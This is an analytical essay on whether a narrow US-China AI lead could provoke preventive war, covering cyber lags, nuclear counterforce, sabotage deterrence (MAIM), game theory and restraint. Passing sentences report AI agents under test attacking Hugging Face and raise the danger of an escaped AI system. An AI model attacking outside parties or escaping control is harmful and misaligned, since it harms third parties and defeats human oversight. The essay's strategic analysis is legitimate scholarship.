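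The United States has been slower with equipment. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, but it had reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

Less is known about China. Anthropic notes that its armed forces are buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for hacking. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, is more cautious. According to a Chinese translation on the news site Huxiu, it says China's models are three to 12 months behind and good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that the military has not deployed them widely because they use too much energy and respond too slowly. Ding adds that China is well behind the United States at sharing technology,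 facilities and staff between civilian firms and the military, although Chinese leaders have made this a priority.

This evidence suggests that the United States leads in fielded AI as well as in models, but the evidence is limited and nearly all of it comes from Americans. Purchase orders show that a military wants a capability, but they don't show that it can use that capability in battle.

### Cyber operations may come first

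Anthropic's timetable is most believable for hacking. AI for hacking is software that can run in an ordinary data centre, and military hackers already have targets and a chain of command. Defenders can also adopt new models quickly. Anthropic reports that with access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and that no military had fielded, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face needed real effort and the help of open-weight models to fend them off.

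Kimi K3, a follower's freely available model, completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The same work would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. The best American models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

A military network with alert defenders is a much harder target, and breaking into one does not destroy the enemy's ships. AI can help to design ships and aircraft, but they still take years to build. Doctrine, a military's settled way of fighting, also takes years to change, because officers have to practise new methods and find out what fails. In a war over territory, an advantage in hacking would help most in the opening days, by disrupting communications and supply. After that, the outcome would depend more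 on forces that had hardly changed since the model came out.

The lag in cyber models is therefore the best available guide to a military gap, but only for cyber operations. It also gives the leader time to prepare, because defenders with the newest closed models can, according to AISI, find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become freely available. Four to seven months is a short time for any organisation that updates its systems once a year.

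### Could either government tell that near parity had arrived?

Kimi K3's reception shows how hard it is to judge the size of the lead. Within a week, people could read both that America's lead had disappeared and that the new model was far behind at hacking. Intelligence agencies have trouble too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that Chinese and Japanese models had narrowed the gap faster than those agencies expected.

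The United States can measure China's models better than China can measure America's. American and British testers can download open Chinese models and examine them for as long as they like. They have also tested closed American models with the safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. Chinese testers can normally use only the public versions, which block much of the dangerous work. A Chinese government that relied on its own tests would therefore tend to underestimate the American lead in hacking, and might think it had reached near parity when it hadn't. The American advantage in testing may not last, since Anthropic sees signs that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models closed.

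Unreleased models make the public lag a less reliable measure of the true lag. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. Suppose the public lag is seven months. If American companies hold their best models for four months before release and Chinese companies hold theirs for one, the true lag is ten months. If those times are reversed, it is four months. A secret state programme could hold a model back indefinitely.

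Even good measurements might not settle the question. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down, and none had a clear answer. Chinese models had trailed in test after test, but many people believed that China was catching up or winning, often because of its strengths in electricity, data or talent. If officials in the leading state fear that they are losing, they may believe near parity has arrived long before it does. That would give the state a motive for preventive action even if its chances had not really fallen.

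Fielded capability is even harder to compare, because no institute can test the two militaries side by side and each hides what it does best. Beijing can study American operations in Iran, but China has not fought a major war since 1979, so Washington has to judge its forces from exercises, purchases and published doctrine. China's own leaders have little more evidence than that. Even if they knew exactly how good their AI models were, they could not be sure how well their forces would use them in a war.

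## Would nuclear retaliation cancel a temporary lead in AI?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so winning a large war with better AI would be little use to either if it then lost its cities. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate. In the formal condition for a preventive attack, retaliation that destroys cities does so much damage that no expected loss of power justifies war. A state that led in AI and could disarm its rival would avoid most of that damage, and might then want to use its lead before losing it.

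Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this possibility on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. They described three ways an attacker can defeat a rival's second-strike capability: destroy the weapons, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival launches.

### What a disarming strike has to destroy

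Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that no state can manage a disarming strike today, but that AI could make one affordable by the mid-2030s.

Missile silos are the easiest targets to find because they never move. But destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and the missile inside can launch within minutes of an order. The attacker's land-based missiles would take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so the defender might fire its own before they landed, which is called launch on warning. An attacker would therefore want to strike from submarines near the coast, whose missiles could arrive in about ten minutes.

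Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. In peacetime most of these trucks sit in known garrisons, but in a crisis they scatter along roads and into tunnels. The United States has no such launchers and relies more on its submarines. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a first strike that missed even one submarine could fail.

Destroying the rival's command system might only delay retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. Command systems may also be hard to destroy, since the American one has more than 150 parts and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground.

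The attacker has to succeed at all of this at once. Suppose the rival has six submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. It would have only a 74 per cent chance of sinking all six. Even at 99 per cent each, it would have a 6 per cent chance of missing at least one.

### How AI could make a disarming strike affordable

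Pimpale thinks these tasks are possible but too expensive at the scale required. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to cancel it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. AI could change the ratio by automating the leader's design, testing and paperwork while the follower's costs stayed the same. He expects the cost of developing and making military hardware to fall about tenfold.

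His evidence comes partly from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on building and launching rockets, which includes office work as well as manual labour and materials. If AI made research, development, administration and sales free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold fall, the cost of building and launching would also have to drop by 68 to 80 per cent.

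Pimpale answers that many parts are expensive because of the intellectual work behind them. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. But star trackers are expensive partly because manufacturers sell so few of them, and a follower without better AI could also lower the price by ordering in bulk.

Even a tenfold fall in price might not be enough for missile defence. In Pimpale's example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only bring it level with the $1 million missile, and a defender usually has to fire several interceptors at each warhead.

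Pimpale gives more detailed figures in a longer version of the argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and each has about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. He thinks AI could cut the price of each from about $70 million to $3 million. The table applies his prices to a case in which one surviving submarine fires 100 warheads and the attacker wants a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all. It assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently.

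| Chance that an interceptor hits | Decoys per warhead | Interceptors needed | Cost at $70 million each | Cost at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | None | 900 | $63 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 90% | None | 300 | $21 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 55% | 9 | 9,000 | $630 billion | $27 billion |

At the lower price, a rich country could easily afford the first two defences. But if the defender can't tell decoys from real warheads, nine decoys per warhead cancel a tenfold fall in the price of interceptors.

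Pimpale's plan also includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, costing roughly $20 billion in total, to hit missiles soon after launch. Radar satellites would look for submarines' wakes and for launchers on roads. Satellites with lasers could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow the ones they found. More accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads. A 0.3-kiloton warhead could destroy a silo if it landed within 10 to 15 metres. Using such small warheads might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which Pimpale thinks would make leaders more willing to order an attack.

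### Physics, countermeasures and no chance to rehearse

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that better AI would overcome the physical difficulties of finding submarines. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided after failing to detect each other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but a state would first have to place them across tens of millions of square miles of ocean, including waters that its rival patrols. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

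The rival would also react, perhaps by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, building dummy launchers or covering roads with netting. None of these countermeasures requires AI as good as the leader's. Pimpale accepts that a defender could hide its launchers from radar within weeks or months. But he thinks the attacker could then develop satellites that detect exhaust fumes leaking through the netting, which would force the defender to build sealed tunnels or electric launchers. Each step would make a cheap mobile force more expensive and less mobile.

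The two sides' estimates of the cost of missile defence differ widely. Winter-Levy says the United States may spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. That is 175 times what Pimpale estimates his orbital interceptors would cost. The two figures cover different systems, but Pimpale's plan depends on prices that no government has yet achieved.

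A state that leads in AI also can't rehearse a disarming strike on the real targets. It can test a sensor or an interceptor, but trying to disable a rival's nuclear command network could start a war. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's list of where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and whether he would act on it.

Luisa Rodriguez, the podcast's host, considers a first strike that is 95 per cent effective. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 600 warheads in 2025, so such a strike would leave about 30. Many academics think that even a much smaller arsenal than the original would deter an attack. American policy has long given more weight to limiting the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A president might therefore value a better chance of disarming China once a war had begun, but still not start one.

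### AI as a way to hide weapons

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help the side hiding more than the side searching. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, explains two reasons Geist gives in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. First, some of the data will be wrong or planted by the enemy, and more data can't by itself show which parts to ignore. Second, the computing needed can grow much faster than the amount of data. If satellites detect 20 objects that could each be any of 20 launchers, there are more than two quintillion ways to match them. Good software doesn't have to check every match, but the problem still gets harder with more objects and sensors.

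Lin adds that this difficulty applies to the worst cases. In ordinary cases, or if an approximate answer is enough, a computer might find the targets in time. But an attacker could rely on that only if it was sure that its rival hadn't deliberately created a hard case.

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, describe how AI could create such cases. In one method, one program produces fakes while another tries to spot them, and both improve by competing. A military could use this method to make decoys whose radar signals look like those of real launchers, or to make real launchers unrecognisable. The military would have plenty of accurate data about its own forces, while the enemy would have only a few examples, some of them false. Geist and Blumenthal call such a system a "fog of war machine". Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review of Geist's book, describes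 these machines as combining deepfakes, false signals and radar deception.

If Geist is right, deception mainly makes an attacker less certain of success. That uncertainty matters less if the attacker has a missile defence that can stop retaliation from a few missed targets, which is why interceptors are so important to Pimpale's plan. Deception can also help an attacker hide its preparations. Geist and Blumenthal expect states to become more nervous when they can't tell how strong their rivals are.

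### What would settle the disagreement

Neither side thinks any state could safely disarm Russia or China today. Both expect AI to improve the search for hidden weapons and the threatened state to respond with countermeasures. But Pimpale thinks a state with better AI would overcome each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent another, while Winter-Levy, Lalwani and Geist think hiding weapons will usually stay easier than finding them.

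The best evidence would be how long a new way of finding submarines keeps working once the other side knows about it. A navy could measure this by hunting its own submarines, giving their crews a year to change tactics and add decoys, and then hunting them again. Pimpale's case would be much stronger if the navy's AI restored the detection rate within months of each change, while the sceptics would be right if cheap decoys defeated the search for years. The results would almost certainly be secret, but outsiders could still track whether interceptor prices were falling faster than decoy prices.

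The Cold War offers some support to each side. The commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s said the navy knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. Winter-Levy accepts that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, perhaps for two decades, so a threatened state doesn't always respond in time. But he thinks the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal. Pimpale believes the United States has since lost much of its ability to track Russian and Chinese submarines.

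### The lead in AI could end before the weapons are ready

Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm its rival. A surveillance network would take two to four years and missile defence three to five. The current lag in AI models is only four to nine months, which is shorter than either would take.

Suppose the leader starts building as soon as its AI is good enough, and the follower reaches the same level seven months later. If building takes two years, the follower has 17 months to work on countermeasures with AI at least as good as the leader had at the start. If building takes five years, it has 53 months. The leader would still have newer models during that time, but it would need a lead of at least two years to finish building before the follower reached that starting level.

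A lead of two years is possible if AI speeds up its own development or if China loses access to chips. AI might also shorten building time, although satellites still need launches and factories still have to learn to make a new product in bulk. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, questions the assumption that a state which develops advanced AI will also use it effectively for military purposes.

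How long the leader could strike safely depends more on the follower's fastest effective countermeasure than on its slowest. If netting and decoys are enough to save some of its launchers, the follower can restore its deterrent within months, and the leader never gets a chance to strike safely. If only new submarines would work, the leader could have a window of up to five years, because Pimpale expects them to take five to seven years even when AI does most of the design. Falling behind would be more dangerous for the United States than for China, because the United States has no mobile launchers.

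The leader's nuclear advantage would therefore peak when its satellites and interceptors were ready, not when its lead in AI models was greatest. By then the two countries' models might be close to parity. The United States' nuclear strength likewise kept growing after its atomic monopoly ended.

Software could give the leader an advantage sooner. Winter-Levy points out that better AI might find launchers in data the United States already collects, and that China might not notice the change. But better AI would not give the leader thousands of interceptors, so the leader would have to attack with almost no room for error, using a system it had never tried in war.

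### A rival could see it being built

A huge network of satellites and interceptors would be impossible to hide. Pimpale expects that long before it was finished, rivals would build more weapons, prepare to launch on warning, threaten satellites, and target the leader's AI and chip industries. China objected strongly when the United States put a missile-defence system in South Korea, even though the system was plausibly meant to defend against North Korea. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that states' beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect how much risk they will take in adding AI to their nuclear forces.

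During construction, the follower would face a commitment problem because it couldn't rely on a promise by the leader never to use its new advantage. While its own nuclear deterrent still worked, the follower could attack satellites or launch sites and threaten nuclear retaliation if the leader hit back. It would therefore have a reason to act early rather than wait for near parity in AI, though less reason if it expected its own AI to catch up soon.

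The leader could try to hide what it was building. Pimpale suggests that it might add radar to communications satellites or disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as a data centre, though the Outer Space Treaty bans putting such weapons there. If the rival discovered the deception, it would have good reason to think an attack was coming.

Catching up could create a different danger if the follower copied the leader's whole programme instead of protecting its own weapons. Two states that could each disarm the other would both gain by striking first in a crisis. Near parity would then create a risk of preemption, even if neither side expected the balance to change.

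### Force below the nuclear level

Nuclear weapons don't prevent every use of force between states that have them. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India fought to retake them but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. Winter-Levy describes contests between nuclear states as a "balance of nerves", in which the side that cares more can threaten to take greater risks. This limits what a stronger state can demand, especially when the other side's territory or government is at stake.

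A short lead in AI could still be useful for smaller aims. Suppose the harm from nuclear retaliation would be 50 times as great as the gain an attacker hoped for. A 2 per cent risk of retaliation would then cancel that gain. A failed disarming strike would carry a far higher risk than that, but a cyberattack on ports or a brief fight over an uninhabited island might carry a much lower one. The leading state could also use AI for hacking almost at once, without spending years building satellites.

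Such an advantage would probably be more useful for causing damage or gaining information than for forcing a rival to give way. Winter-Levy notes that states have usually failed to coerce nuclear-armed opponents with cyberattacks and economic sanctions. The United States and South Korea have a combined economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they have had little success changing its behaviour on the issues it cares about most.

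Limited attacks could also raise the risk of accidental nuclear war. Lin notes that senior American officers want to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems more closely. If other countries do the same, an attacker that breaks into a network to disrupt ships or aircraft might also disrupt nuclear warnings or orders. The rival could mistake this for the start of a disarming strike and have only minutes to decide whether to fire.

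## Would a state attack to keep an AI lead or to deny one to a rival?

Nuclear weapons make it dangerous to attack another great power, but some strategists think a race for AGI could give a state enough reason to do it. The leader might use force to remain the only country with AGI, and the follower might use it to stop the leader from becoming the only one. The follower would have to act before the leader had AGI or had put it to military use, so it would be relying on a forecast. The leader would act later, after seeing what its own system could do.

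### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

In a study for RAND, an American research institute, Burdette and Demelash think war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. They based this ranking on three scenarios and kept it when they revised the study. Their 2025 working paper compares preventive wars. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares preventive attacks, which could include a raid or an act of sabotage short of war.

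In *Import AI 430*, his newsletter on AI research, Clark quotes the four variables in the revised version: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The table applies them to the two attacks. Its entries are inferences from the variables, not scores from the RAND researchers.

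| Variable | Follower attacks to prevent a monopoly | Leader attacks to preserve a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Perhaps enormous, but still a forecast | Loss of an advantage the leader has already seen |
| Chance that an attack works | Lower, against a stronger state | Higher, especially if AGI helps to plan the attack |
| Cost | Retaliation by a stronger nuclear state | Retaliation by a weaker nuclear state |
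| Belief that conflict is inevitable | Strong if the follower expects the leader to dominate it | Strong if the leader expects the follower to use AGI against it |

The leader's better evidence and better odds support the ranking. The leader also has less need to attack, because a state that already has AGI can use it to keep improving its AI, strengthen its defences or slow the follower with export controls.

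RAND's researchers think the danger is greatest if governments expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect whichever state builds it first to keep its advantage for a long time. A lasting advantage would give the trailing state a strong reason to stop the leading one, but the leading state could let its rival build AGI later without losing that advantage. The leading state has the most reason to attack if AGI is very powerful and its own advantage is fragile.

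A leader with a fragile monopoly would have little time to decide. If the follower reached AGI after the current lag of four to nine months in frontier models, the monopoly would last less than a year. In 1963 and 1964, the American government spent 17 months considering an attack on China's nuclear sites before deciding against it. An attack to preserve an AGI monopoly would therefore come when the two sides' AI models were only months apart, even if their armed forces were still very unequal.

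### Sabotage before the leader pulls away

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, argued that the state behind in AI would act first. They expected no great power to let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival might lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. RAND's Michael Mazarr, in his essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes their claim that states would disable such a project before it succeeded.

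Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no government will bid for dominance if every government expects sabotage in response.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims about a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) that the United States is winning. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone. The second is that China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months. The third is that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 per cent and each of the others about 60 per cent, assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these probabilities gives the whole argument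 about a 25 per cent chance of being right.

His figures also imply a 42 per cent chance that China would carry out such attacks, and a 17 per cent chance that it would do so and the United States would refuse to back down. These are one analyst's guesses. They are not as far from Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of war as they look, because most of the attacks Delaney has in mind would be milder than war. He ranks the options by severity:

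- cyberattacks on data centres and on the training of new models
- sabotage that nobody can trace, such as hiring criminals to cut cables
- assassination of leading researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and power supplies
- nuclear strikes on AI facilities, or nuclear explosions high above the country to destroy electronics

Delaney thinks each step down this list is much less likely than the one before. China could start near the top and stop as soon as the United States agreed to negotiate.

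The follower might need only the first few items on the list. If it lagged by seven months, delaying the leader by six would leave it only one month behind, provided its own work continued. The follower would then be attacking because it was behind, and near parity could be the result of the attack.

The speed of AI progress limits when such an attack could happen. If American AI went from human level to superintelligence in weeks, China might find out too late to act. If the change took many years, the United States might never get far enough ahead to threaten China. Delaney thinks that a transition lasting months to years would give China both a reason and the time to act.

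### A game of mutual sabotage

Root (2026) uses game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* to examine the incentive to sabotage. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. In his model, the American and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but both choose sabotage.

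The payoffs below are invented for illustration. In each cell, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by holding back. Sabotage is the better choice in both cases, and China faces the same incentives, so both sabotage and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both held back.

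Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because players who meet again can usually punish betrayal, which gives them a reason to cooperate. One possible explanation is that a state that wins decisively in one round may never face punishment in the next.

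In his last model, Root includes the shared dangers of misuse, of AI spreading to more states and groups, and of AI that pursues the wrong goals, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. In the table, suppose that a state that gets ahead through sabotage may lose control of its own AI, and that this risk lowers its payoff from 4 to 2. Each state now does better to hold back if its rival holds back, but it still does better to sabotage if its rival does, so each needs some confidence that the other will hold back before it will cooperate.

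In these games, sabotage is a single choice with a known result. A government considering sabotage would have to guess how much damage it could do, whether the other side would trace the attack, and how that side would respond.

### Doubts about deterrence by sabotage

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) reply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, arguing that a threat to destroy a rival's AI is not believable. Their main objections, as Mazarr recounts them in his later essay, are that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, that neither could expect reliable enough intelligence on its rival's progress to justify a war, and that AI development has no obvious point at which to attack.

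They also think the threat may encourage the race it is meant to stop. If a state reaches superintelligence before it is attacked, it might be able to block the attack, so it has a reason to hurry. Its rival knows this and has a reason to strike earlier, on weaker evidence. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and a misunderstanding could start a war.

Mazarr adds that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Mutual assured destruction worked because each side had a second-strike capability and could safely wait to see what the other did. MAIM depends on AI projects being easy to destroy, which makes waiting dangerous.

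Delaney answers some of these objections. A threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. For example, Russia can't be sure which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. A series of small attacks could also show where the limits are, without those limits being announced beforehand. And governments can come to accept ideas they once found absurd. Few strategists in the 1930s would have believed that the threat of destroying whole cities could keep the peace.

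These replies work better for hacking than for missiles. States already break into each other's computers without starting wars, so a cyberattack on a data centre would escalate a familiar practice. But the victim may repair the damage and improve its security, which leaves the attacker with harsher options if it still wants to stop the project. The United States might also advance so gradually that no single step seemed to justify them.

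### How much time an attack would buy

Bombing data centres does limited lasting damage, because the chips they hold are a small part of what the victim will soon have. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every ten months, and an attacker destroys 90 per cent of the stock but spares the chip factories. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country will be back to its original stock in about nine months. A model that needed twice the original stock would be about five months late, and one that needed four times as much would be only about three months late.

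Destroying the chip factories would delay the leader for longer than destroying its data centres, but the loss of the factories would matter much less once the leader had installed all the chips it needed for superintelligence. An attack on the data centres would cause the most delay if it came shortly before the leader started training its decisive model. The follower would therefore have to choose between attacking the factories before it had good evidence of a threat and attacking the data centres when it might already be too late.

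In a computer model of such attacks, the delay is roughly one to five years. The longer delays require the attacker to destroy factories as well as data centres and to keep bombing as the victim rebuilds. An attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of at most about three years. Even these results assume that the attacker hits several dozen sites, and the victim could recover much of the loss by giving its surviving chips to its best laboratory. The estimates depend on uncertain forecasts of chip production and of the extent to which better software can replace chips.

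A year or more is still long compared with the current lag in AI models. A follower that was seven months behind and delayed the leader by a year would move five months ahead, while a leader that delayed the follower by a year would increase its lead to 19 months. Retaliation could cancel either gain. If each side delayed the other by a year, the gap would stay the same, and both would have lost a year and risked nuclear war.

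In the earlier example from Fearon's model, an attack that gained a five-year delay made sense for a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning only if it expected that chance to fall by at least about 0.11. A shorter delay requires a larger expected fall.

| Years of delay after the year of the attack | Smallest fall in the leader's chance of winning that makes war pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 |
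| 2 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.11 |

A one-year delay would justify a war only if the leader expected its chance of winning to drop from 80 to 36 per cent. These figures use the model's low value for the losses from war, not the losses from a nuclear exchange.

### Does near parity calm the follower?

A state that trails in AI and fears domination has less to fear as the gap narrows. Delaney points out that superintelligence has no threshold that gives supremacy to whoever crosses it a week early. Supremacy depends on the gap in capability, and China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power if its AI remains nearly as good as America's. China may also expect to keep up, either because progress is gradual or because its spies can go on stealing American models, and so have no need to attack.

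The most dangerous time would then be when the follower saw the leader pulling away. This is almost the reverse of the idea that a follower waits until it has caught up and then attacks.

Mazarr likewise thinks a country is safer if it stays close to its rival in AI. He expects superintelligence to come from many small advances, with some fields moving faster than others. Discoveries would need testing and factories would need time to make new products, so no country would suddenly gain control over the rest. He wants the United States to invest enough that it never falls decisively behind, and to prepare its society for attacks and accidents. He thinks neither the American nor the Chinese government behaves as if a decisive moment were near. American leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a long competition in which putting AI to use matters as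 much as having the best model.

However, two countries with nearly equal models may still have unequal AI capabilities. Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete with the United States even with the same models, because it has fewer chips. A country with ten times the computing power can run roughly ten times as many copies of the same system. Those copies could do more research, so the gap between the models might start to widen soon after the follower had stolen or copied the leader's best one. Near parity would therefore reassure a follower only if it expected the parity to last.

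A small gap also does not reduce the danger that the leader will lose control of its AI. An escaped AI system would threaten a country one month behind as much as one three years behind. Near parity could increase the fear of losing control, because companies in a close race have less time for testing. The follower might then want to stop the leader's project to protect itself, although by the same reasoning it should also stop its own.

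A follower may want something other than safety. Delaney's argument addresses the fear that would drive a preventive attack, but not the desire for territory or influence that might drive an opportunistic one. Near parity would calm a government that mainly wanted to survive, but it could encourage one that had long wanted to use force and held back because the leader was stronger.

### What governments believe about AGI

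If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would limit what a lead in AI could achieve, a follower can survive without attacking, however far behind it falls, and a leader gains less from a monopoly than it might hope. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he worries more that AGI could help small groups build weapons of mass destruction or turn a country's people against one another. Neither side could solve those problems by bombing the other's data centres.

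Mueller emphasises in the same collection that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI. Even if Fearon is right about what AGI can do, a state might attack because it believes otherwise. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

Disbelief in superintelligence may currently help to prevent war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to treat superintelligence as science fiction, because nobody has experienced it. Rendall et al. find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They consider losing control of AI a graver danger, and the same complacency could lead governments to neglect that risk.

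This protection could disappear quickly. Rendall and his co-authors think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. President Trump already says that whoever wins AI wins. He may be thinking more about economic competition than war, but a Chinese official could take it as a statement of military intent.

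Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Officials who understand how powerful AGI might become can prepare for it but may also be readier to attack, while keeping them ignorant is dangerous too. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Their doubts may keep China calm for now, but if they are wrong, China could realize late and suddenly how far behind it is.

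Chinese leaders might also misjudge who controls American AI. Private companies build it, but after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite this as a reason a rival might feel threatened by an American company's breakthrough even if the government had little to do with it.

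Experts disagree about whether a faster race would help. Kreps argues that it could, if both sides were open about their progress, because governments would spend less time guessing what the other has. Brundage thinks speed is the danger, since companies and countries that rush neglect safety and security. A fast race also gives a follower less time to find out whether a widening gap is temporary.

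### Can the leader reassure the follower?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use a decisive advantage to destroy them. They call this strategy restraint, and it would let the United States keep its lead.

A simple promise not to crush a rival would do little to reassure it. Suppose an aggressive leader could gain 100 by crushing its rival and would lose 10 in reputation by breaking its word. It would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough and then break it. A peaceful leader would make the same promise, so the rival would learn nothing from it. The promise would be convincing only if the penalty for breaking it were greater than 100, and a state that dominated the world might escape any penalty.

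That difficulty, a version of the commitment problem, is one of two that Patell and Guest describe. The other is that governments change. A president may sincerely intend never to attack, but a successor may not share that intention, and having overwhelming power might change the president's mind. China therefore can't rely on what it learns about American intentions today.

The United States could try to make it difficult or impossible for even a later US government to attack. Patell and Guest consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, and using hardware to prevent models from gaining certain abilities. Delaney suggests instructing AI systems not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. China would have to be able to check that the rule existed and worked. The United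 States might be unwilling to limit itself so severely.

China is easier to reassure if it is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether the United States would use it to destroy China. Suppose China puts these chances at 50, 50 and 40 per cent, each assuming that the ones before it are true. It would then put the overall danger at 10 per cent, and persuading it to halve the last figure would reduce that to 5 per cent. If China were certain of the first two, halving the last figure would still leave the danger at 20 per cent.

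A follower that expects to catch up is also easier to reassure, because the leader's promise of restraint has to last only until then. If China is seven months behind and closing the gap, American restraint may need to hold for a year or two, perhaps within one presidency, whereas if the gap is growing, China has to trust every future American government to keep the promise.

### Should AI be hard to attack?

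Mueller describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack: make it unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish it, or make peace more attractive. A state can't easily threaten to punish cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination, because it may not be able to prove who was responsible. That makes protection more important. According to Clark, the RAND researchers recommend spreading AI development across several well-protected data centres, so that an attacker couldn't stop it by destroying a few.

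Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy in which the United States makes its AI industry hard to disrupt and develops ways to counter whatever weapons a rival's AI produces. The strategy does not depend on winning the AI race or slowing it down. Mazarr proposes similar protection, along with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI.

Supporters of MAIM have reason to want AI projects to stay vulnerable, since in their view the threat of sabotage keeps the peace. Delaney suggests, without endorsing the idea, that such a policy might include building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals can see what is happening inside. Someone who prefers an American victory would instead harden the data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

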